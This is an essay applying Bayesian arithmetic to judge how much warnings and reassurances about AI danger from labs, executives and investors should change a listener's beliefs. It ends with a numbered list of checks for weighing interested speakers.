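*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes how to measure the strength of arguments, including ad hominem ones, by how much they should change a reasonable person's beliefs. A warning's strength depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't.

Suppose that before anyone speaks, there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. A careful speaker warns about 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and the speaker warns about 18 of them. The other 80 are safe and the speaker warns about eight. So 18 of the 26 warnings, or 69 percent, are correct. The general formula is:

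chance of danger after a warning = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × s)

Here p is the chance of danger before the warning, d is the share of dangerous models the speaker warns about, and s is the share of safe models the speaker warns about. For the careful speaker, the formula gives 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 0.69.

The table compares the careful speaker with three others. The last column shows the effect of adding a positive result from an independent test that is ten times as likely to be positive if the model is dangerous as if it is not.

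| Speaker | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Chance of danger after the warning | After the warning and the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 69% | 96% |
| Eager | 90% | 50% | 31% | 82% |
| Indiscriminate | 90% | 90% | 20% | 71% |
| Reluctant | 40% | 2% | 83% | 98% |

The indiscriminate speaker's warning isn't evidence either way, so it leaves the chance of danger at 20 percent. Even if the labs' warnings are marketing, it doesn't follow that there is nothing to worry about. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to warn about a safe model than a dangerous one. A company might do that if it boasted about imaginary dangers and hid real ones, but a critic would have to show that it did.

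The reluctant speaker's warning is the strongest evidence of danger, although this speaker fails to warn about most of the dangerous models. If Zuckerberg announced that one of Meta's models could help terrorists make a biological weapon, it would be reasonable to take him very seriously. His silence would be much less informative. The reluctant speaker's silence lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20 to 13 percent, whereas the careful speaker's silence lowers it to 3 percent.

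The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose an investor calls 90 percent of safe models safe, but also 60 percent of dangerous ones. Hearing this investor call a model safe should lower the chance of danger from 20 percent to about 14 percent. If the investor calls every model safe, the chance should stay at 20 percent.

In real life, nobody knows these percentages. A listener who thinks a speaker is equally likely to be careful or indiscriminate should give the warning the same weight as the eager speaker's, because the average of 10 and 90 percent is 50. A speaker's record can help the listener estimate the percentages. Anthropic has sometimes said that a model fell short of one of its danger thresholds, so it doesn't claim every danger for every model. But it has warned about AI in general since it was founded, so another general warning adds little for someone who has heard the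 others. An announcement that it no longer feared extinction would be more informative.

Testing helps less when only the lab has seen the result. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, uses a "lie factor" for evidence that reaches us through a witness. This is the chance that the witness reports evidence that doesn't exist, divided by the chance that the witness reports evidence that does. A perfect test would be positive for every dangerous model and no safe one. If a lab always reported a positive result, but also claimed one in a tenth of the cases where the test was negative, its lie factor would be 0.1. A reported positive would then raise the chance of danger from 20 percent to only 71 percent. A better test wouldn't help, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether the lab's report is true.

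### A set of checks

These checks apply equally to people who warn about AI and people who say it is safe. They are listed in order because an early check can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Find out exactly what the speaker is claiming. "AI is dangerous" and "the fears are overblown" are both too vague to check. A useful claim names the system, the harm and roughly when it could happen.

2. Separate what the speaker shows from what the speaker asks people to believe. If the data or the argument is public, judge that, or find someone competent who has, and ignore the motive.

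3. Look for a test by someone who doesn't gain from the answer, and find out how much control the company had over it. A university post doesn't guarantee independence. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study reporting that most of the computer science academics it covered had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. A good safety record isn't a test of every danger either. As they point out, the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

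4. Ask what the speaker would have said if the facts were different. A lab that sometimes reports low risk is more informative when it warns, and an investor who sometimes admits a danger is more informative when he dismisses one.

5. Work out what the speaker gains or loses by the statement, including money, status and the approval of colleagues. Then see whether people without those interests agree. Swoboda and colleagues note that the academics, politicians and others who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction often didn't share the technology executives' interests. People without investments in AI also doubt the danger.

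6. Count independent sources rather than voices. Two eager speakers who reach their views separately raise the chance of danger from 20 to 45 percent. If the second only repeats the first, it stays at 31. This applies to researchers who share a funder and to sceptics who all cite the same essay.

7. If the claim still depends on an interested speaker's word, give it less weight and move back towards the estimate that the other evidence supports. Someone who distrusts both Amodei and Andreessen should end up close to where they would have been if neither had spoken.
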